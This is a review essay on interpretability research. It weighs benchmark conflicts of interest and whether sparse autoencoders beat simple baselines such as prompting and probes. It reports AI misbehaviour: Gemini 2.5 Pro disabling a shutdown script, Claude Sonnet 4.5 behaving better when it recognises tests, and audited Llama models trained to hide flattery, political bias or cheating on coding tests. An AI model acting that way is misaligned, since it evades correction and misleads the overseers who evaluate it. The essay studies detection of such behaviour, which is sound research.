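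RAVEL and SAEBench also evaluate methods that their own developers helped create. RAVEL, from 2024, tests whether a method can change one fact about a city without changing others. It also introduced a version of DAS, which performed best. SAEBench, from 2025, compares only SAEs, so its developers had a stake in particular designs rather than in SAEs in general. Some of them had helped develop Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. These did best at separating concepts but slightly worse on the usual measures of reconstruction. Outside researchers can run both benchmarks because the RAVEL data and the SAEBench code are public.

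MIB later adopted part of RAVEL. For a city's continent in Gemma, DAS produced the right effect in 75% of cases, averaged over layers, compared with 64% for the best alternative, selected SAE latents. Two of MIB's authors, Geiger and Jing Huang, also co-wrote RAVEL and AxBench, so the poor results for SAEs in AxBench and MIB are not fully independent findings.

Still, a large group whose members favour different methods is probably more neutral than a single laboratory. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who all worked on MIB, argued in the same year that SAEs are good for steering. Their involvement makes it more likely that someone would object to an unfair test of SAEs before publication. But if every member of a large group prefers methods that learn from labelled data, they may all overlook the same flaw.

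### The case for letting developers build benchmarks

Developers who don't build benchmarks also have a stake in the results. Someone who has spent a year on a steering method has an incentive not to compare it with prompting, and if they leave prompting out, readers won't see a losing score that might make them suspicious. Wu and colleagues at least included the strongest competing method in their table. Barring developers from benchmarking would exclude many of the people who know how to run the methods.

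Nor does an interest determine what people publish. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported its negative results on SAEs after releasing its own, Gemma Scope.

Christopher Potts, one of AxBench's authors, argues that benchmarks help less famous groups to be heard, because an unusual idea that scores well is likely to get a hearing. Without benchmarks, he says, a field follows fashion, and popular groups get attention whatever they do while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. Potts says his team built AxBench in a few months on a very small budget, so a company like Anthropic could easily afford to produce a new version every week. He also recognises the danger that benchmarks will lead researchers to keep refining old ideas to raise their scores instead of trying something new.

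Potts has a stake in this argument, since AxBench brought his group attention, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Similarly, when authors include their own method in a benchmark, that isn't evidence that they biased the results, but it does give readers a reason to check first how they ran the closest rivals and where the score came from. The argument also supports having benchmarks more than it supports letting their builders compete, since an unknown group could get attention just as well on a benchmark that someone else had built.

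### Disclosure, rival tuning and separation

The easiest remedy is for authors to say which methods are theirs. AxBench's abstract says that ReFT-r1 is new, but readers have to check the reference list to learn that LoReFT came from the same group. A mark beside both names in the results table would have made this obvious.

Authors can also invite rival developers to tune their own methods for the benchmark. For a steering benchmark, the organisers could publish some of the concepts, give each team the same computing budget, and score the submitted methods on concepts that only the organisers have seen. They would also have to develop their own entry without using the hidden concepts. Asking rivals for advice is a weaker version of this. Nanda's suggestions to Wu and colleagues may have helped, but a team of SAE developers running the method might have noticed that latents which detect a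 concept often fail to produce it. Some rivals will decline to take part, and the paper should then say so.

*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2026) proposes completely separating the development of statistical methods from the design of the benchmarks that test them. Researchers usually test these methods on simulated data because they then know the correct answer, and the people who invent a method normally also write the simulations. Under the proposal, a field would first collect its existing methods, simulations and performance measures in one shared benchmark. Anyone with a new method would then run it on the existing simulations and add the results. New simulations and measures would be separate contributions that receive the same scrutiny as new methods, and whoever contributed them would test all the existing methods on them.

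Bartoš and colleagues suggest that researchers with opposing views design the first version of a benchmark together, in an adversarial collaboration, to keep one group from skewing it. Alternatively, some groups could write the simulations while others implement the methods.

Bartoš and colleagues built a prototype benchmark for methods that correct for publication bias in meta-analyses. Bartoš had co-developed one of these methods, RoBMA. They disclosed this and stated that other researchers had developed all the simulations.

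Even this careful arrangement leaves a gap, because Bartoš and colleagues added some of the performance measures themselves. One is the positive likelihood ratio, which divides how often a test reports an effect when one exists by how often it reports one when none exists. A test that reports an effect in 80% of the cases with one and 40% of the cases without has a ratio of 2. On average, this ratio was low for every method except RoBMA. Other researchers devised this standard measure, and it may well reveal a real strength of RoBMA. But the choice of measures can favour a method as much as the choice of data, so a complete separation would have to cover both.

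A shared benchmark also needs maintainers, who may have favourite methods. Bartoš and colleagues would host the benchmark on an open platform, where anyone can propose additions and the maintainers recheck a random part of the submitted results. If the maintainers lose interest, others can copy the benchmark and continue it. The same freedom to copy would let a group that distrusted AxBench's judge replace it and keep the concepts, but readers couldn't compare the copy's scores with the originals.

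## What it means when an interpretability method loses to a simple one

Researchers can accept every score in a benchmark and still disagree about what the scores mean. When a linear probe beats an SAE probe, the result may reflect a weakness in SAEs, or somebody may have chosen a task where no interpretability method could help much. Several researchers who ran these comparisons have argued about this in public since 2025, and not all of them are clearly supporters or critics of SAEs.

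### Usefulness as the standard

Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind worked on both the harmful-intent study and the probing study with 113 datasets. They hold that a method people justify by its usefulness must beat strong baselines on tasks that somebody cares about. Detecting harmful intent is such a task, so Nanda counts that result against SAEs. He also considers the size of the gap important because it suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concept.

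Nanda says this study alone didn't change his mind. SAEs had also been disappointing at unlearning (removing chosen knowledge from a model), and their few practical successes either seemed contrived to him or involved discovery.

The same view shapes Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post whose writing Nanda led. His team no longer aims for a complete account of how a network works. Each project now needs a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal for future ones. The team advises researchers to try the easiest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only when those fail. It regrets measuring progress on SAEs in 2024 by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations. Nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to become useful.

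In one of the post's examples, the researchers did not need access to the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, and it sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. Once the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

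In another example, editing the activations did help. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that its rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. The usual remedy would have been better test data, but it is very hard to make the data realistic enough. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't beat it.

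According to the post, baselines are needed mainly for claims about methods, while a claim about a model needs a prediction that could turn out wrong. For example, researchers found SAE latents that seemed to track whether a model had information about the person or thing in a question. Steering with these latents made the model invent answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, or decline questions it could have answered. This result supports the claim about the model even if a simpler method would have found the same direction.

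### Two lessons from a strong baseline

Sam Marks, who works at Anthropic, agrees that baselines matter but thinks researchers often draw the wrong conclusion from them. In an exchange with Nanda and Rajamanoharan, Marks distinguished two things a strong baseline can show. The first is that a task was easier than it seemed, so an SAE's success on it is weaker evidence for SAEs. The second is that interpretability beats other approaches on fewer tasks than researchers believed, which makes the whole field less important.

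How much of each lesson to draw depends on the baseline. Marks takes the success of semantic search in the auditing game almost entirely as a lesson about the field. When linear probes exposed the same dataset flaws as SAE latents, credit mostly moved from one interpretability technique to another. But he doesn't count every probe as interpretability. If researchers use a probe only to sort texts and never look at the direction it learned, he considers it an ordinary machine-learning baseline. By that standard, the harmful-intent result is a loss for interpretability in general, and SAEs just happened to be the method tested.

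Marks also doubts that the study tested what people had hoped for from SAEs. It tested whether classifiers that depend on only a few concepts cope better with unfamiliar texts, which could be false even if SAEs were perfect. He would accept an experiment in which a person reads the latents' labels and decides which latents the classifier may use, as in SHIFT.

This stems from a disagreement about what interpretability is for. Marks attributes only about 35% of its expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He expects most of the value to come from cases where no available data isolate the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model might give the answer its human trainer believes instead of the one it has worked out itself. Both habits produce the same answer when the trainer is right, and the training label is wrong when the trainer is wrong. Labelled answers therefore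 can't be used to train a probe to distinguish the two habits, but someone who could recognise them inside the model could switch one off.

SHIFT was a small demonstration of this idea, since it removed the influence of gender without any data that separated gender from profession. Marks thinks the demonstration is less impressive because deleting gendered words also worked, but that the argument is still sound.

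A reader of the exchange asked whether such cases would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. This is a good objection, because creating data is also a method and should get equal effort. Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests is probably the best available answer.

Rajamanoharan largely accepts both lessons. He compares SAEs to clustering, which gives a quick first impression of a dataset but often groups things in odd ways. He thinks that once a researcher has a hypothesis, a supervised method will probably test it better. He still considers interpretability worth pursuing, because just questioning a model may not always be enough.

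### Whether prompting is a fair opponent

Jørgensen and Hansen write that prompting can seem an unfair baseline for steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions, but they acknowledge that the comparison is important for most practical uses.

A user who only wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a recipe probably has no reason to care that prompting relies on instruction training. Someone else has already paid for that training, and the user benefits from it for free. Handicapping prompting to make the comparison more even would give that user the wrong ranking.

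The objection is more relevant to what a comparison shows about SAEs. If a latent for baseball reliably makes the model write about baseball, its label is probably right, even if a prompt does the job better. Repeating AxBench on a base model, which has had no instruction training, would also help measure how much prompting's performance depends on that training. If prompting's lead disappeared there, Jørgensen and Hansen would be right about its source, though prompting would remain the better choice on chat models.

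An instruction may also defeat its own purpose. Telling a model that it isn't being tested could easily make it suspect a test, whereas a steering vector adds nothing to the text the model reads.

### Discovering concepts that nobody named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the best-known defeats of SAEs all involve known concepts. In AxBench and the probing study, somebody names a concept and the method has to produce or detect it. They think SAEs are better suited to questions whose answer is a concept, such as what popular headlines have in common, which a linear probe can't answer. Tom McGrath of Goodfire took a similar position in the exchange with Nanda, calling unsupervised learning the only way to learn something new.

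They also point out that errors do less harm in discovery. A wrong label directly spoils detection and steering. But if an SAE suggests that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks, a researcher can label headlines for surprise and check whether those get more clicks, without using the SAE again.

The main evidence comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, by the same group. Their method works in three steps:

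1. Train an SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text.
2. Select the latents that best predict an outcome, such as clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent. The description is the hypothesis.

This works only if the description is nearly as predictive as the latent. Let Y be the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let S be the difference in average Y between texts with and without some property. Movva and colleagues prove that

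S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the two shares of texts that the latent and the description leave out)

Precision and recall measure how often the latent and the description pick out the same texts. Suppose each picks out 10% of headlines and they agree on 85% of those. Then δ = 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17. If the latent raises the chance of a click by 30 percentage points, the description must raise it by at least 13. With only 70% agreement, δ is 0.33, which is larger than the latent's effect, so the description is no longer guaranteed to raise the chance of a click at all.

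They tested the method on headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, while none of the three baselines produced more than 24 significant ones. The method was also more than ten times as fast as recent methods that rely on language models throughout, and cost less than a tenth as much.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of different chatbots using an SAE trained on activations of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers ran the answers through Llama, recorded which of the SAE's roughly 61,500 labelled latents were active in each, and looked for latents that were active more often in one chatbot's answers than in the others'. A language model turned these into at most ten hypotheses, and a judge checked how often each one held. The differences were larger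 on average than those proposed by two baselines that used only language models, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much. For example, the researchers found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models.

They also hid ten texts with a planted pattern, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary texts. The SAE method found the patterns. A language model that read all 1,000 texts at once found them when the texts were in some random orders but not others.

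These results are more favourable to SAEs than anything in AxBench or the probing study, but both teams built the method they were promoting and also ran the baselines. Searching for planted pairs of properties also suits a method that counts pairs of active latents. A stronger baseline would have a language model label each text separately and then count with a program, although that would cost more. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the SAEs' lead in comparing models may not last. Nanda co-authored both that paper and Jiang and colleagues' paper.

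Jiang and colleagues' cost figures also exclude the training of the SAE, which Goodfire had already done, and cover only the tokens that each analysis used. In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a set of notes on a comic song about the field, Potts estimates that the training compute for Gemma Scope would cost $210,000 to $350,000. That is for a whole collection of SAEs, so a single one costs much less. But if using an SAE saved $30 per analysis, it would take 7,000 analyses to recover even the lower figure. Potts also doubts that SAEs allow unconstrained discovery, because their dictionary size is fixed and nobody has shown that training reliably finds a model's most important concepts.

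In both studies, the SAE helped analyse a collection of texts. Neither study shows that an SAE can discover something hidden in the model whose activations it reads, which is what an auditor would want it to do.

### Reading a model's internals or just asking it questions

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, 2026) tested this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was then trained not to confess it.

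The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The three best tools work without access to activations:

- Text completion drops the chat format and lets the target continue a piece of raw text.
- User sampling makes the target write the user's next message.
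- Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's answer.

In the best versions of these tools, a helper model wrote many different inputs for the target.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
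| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five tools used the target's activations, and their results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target. The tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on targets that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on targets with the stronger training. SAEs helped little on any type of target.

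SAEs did help in one case, where the target was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active latents pointed to AI governance. With prefilling, the investigator found it in 15 of 16, and did equally well using text completion with a helper. In another case, the latents pointed to the format of programming problems, a useful clue for a model that cheats on coding tests, but the investigator didn't work out what it meant.

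This result is a problem for the argument about known and unknown concepts. The investigator didn't know what it was looking for, so SAEs should have been most useful here, and Peng and colleagues list auditing among their promising uses. But the comparison wasn't quite fair. Without the helper, the question-only tools were no better than chat, which suggests that much of their lead came from the helper's varied inputs. The SAE tool used activations from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered a narrow behaviour. A fairer comparison would run the SAE on the helper's inputs too.

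Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a success for internal methods. Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language-model agent compare activations before and after fine-tuning, and it identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompting baselines did. The method requires a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. It may also work less well on real models, because the tested models were trained on one narrow behaviour, which leaves unusually clear traces.

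Several other papers from 2026 suggest that which method wins depends on how open the target model is about itself. *Pando* (2026) compares targets that explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations are truthful, question-only prompting matches or beats every internal method. *Pando* also warns that a tool can appear to reveal something inside a model when it has only led the investigator to ask better questions, so it compares each internal method with a question-only baseline that has the same budget and the same record of the target's answers.

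*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, among models with planted medical biases, those that stated their bias more often were also caught more often by an auditor that could only ask questions (correlation 0.79). Whether an interpretability method beats a simple one therefore depends partly on how the builders chose to train the target models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours will also help find ones that arise naturally.

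Some researchers accept lower accuracy for the sake of understanding. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which is about monitoring AI agents' decisions to use tools, probes on raw activations beat probes on SAE latents on every predictive measure, for both models tested. The paper keeps the SAE anyway, because its latents are easier to inspect when something goes wrong in a field like finance. This is a reasonable trade if inspection helps. One could test that by comparing how quickly people trace errors using the latents and using the texts on which a raw probe scores highest.

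### Exploration before fixed metrics

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic object to judging interpretability by benchmarks this early. Potts summarises their essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research* as arguing that a field still working out its goals needs room to explore, without fixed metrics or settled conventions about what counts as a result.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thinks it is almost impossible to say in advance what the most important breakthroughs will be good for, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by benefits expected within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more narrowly that interpretability methods carry extra overhead that question-only baselines don't, so keeping whichever method wins may not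 mean keeping the one that improves understanding.

Potts has some sympathy with Olah and Jermyn, but his background in linguistics makes him wary. Noam Chomsky presented Minimalism as a research programme in 1995, and linguists joke that it still hasn't become a theory after more than 30 years. Potts thinks researchers could explore freely and still compare their methods, since a laboratory can easily replace a benchmark like AxBench when the laboratory's ideas change.

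Researchers can still be tempted to climb a leaderboard even when testing takes few resources. Lindsey's team compromises by exploring without a target and using objective tasks mainly to check its findings. Its work on Sonnet 4.5 began when the team wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. However, the team had early access to a new model that hardly anyone had studied. Google DeepMind advises researchers without that advantage to set a time limit on exploration, and its own team aims for two weeks.

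### Evidence that would decide between the positions

To test Marks's position, researchers could give two teams the same budget to remove a flaw that the existing data don't isolate and that a list of words can't capture. One team would write new training examples, and the other would use the model's internals. If the first team usually won, the cases Marks has in mind would be rare in practice. If it kept failing because its examples looked artificial, like tests that a model can recognise as tests, he would have a strong case.

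To test SAEs for discovery, somebody with no stake in them could repeat the two text-analysis studies with current language models as baselines. The models should be able to write programs and get the same budget, including a share of the SAE's training cost. A clear win for SAEs would support Peng and colleagues. If the gap closed, SAEs would have been a cheap substitute for language models that were not yet good enough at reading large collections of text.

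Rajamanoharan's hope that internal methods will matter more as questioning becomes less effective can already be partly tested, and the early evidence doesn't support it. The average success rate was only 22.2% on the hardest targets in AuditBench, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. No tool, internal or otherwise, beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, so internal methods gained little advantage even where questioning was less effective. His view would gain support if internal tools started to outperform questioning on targets like these, especially at finding flaws that nobody had planted.
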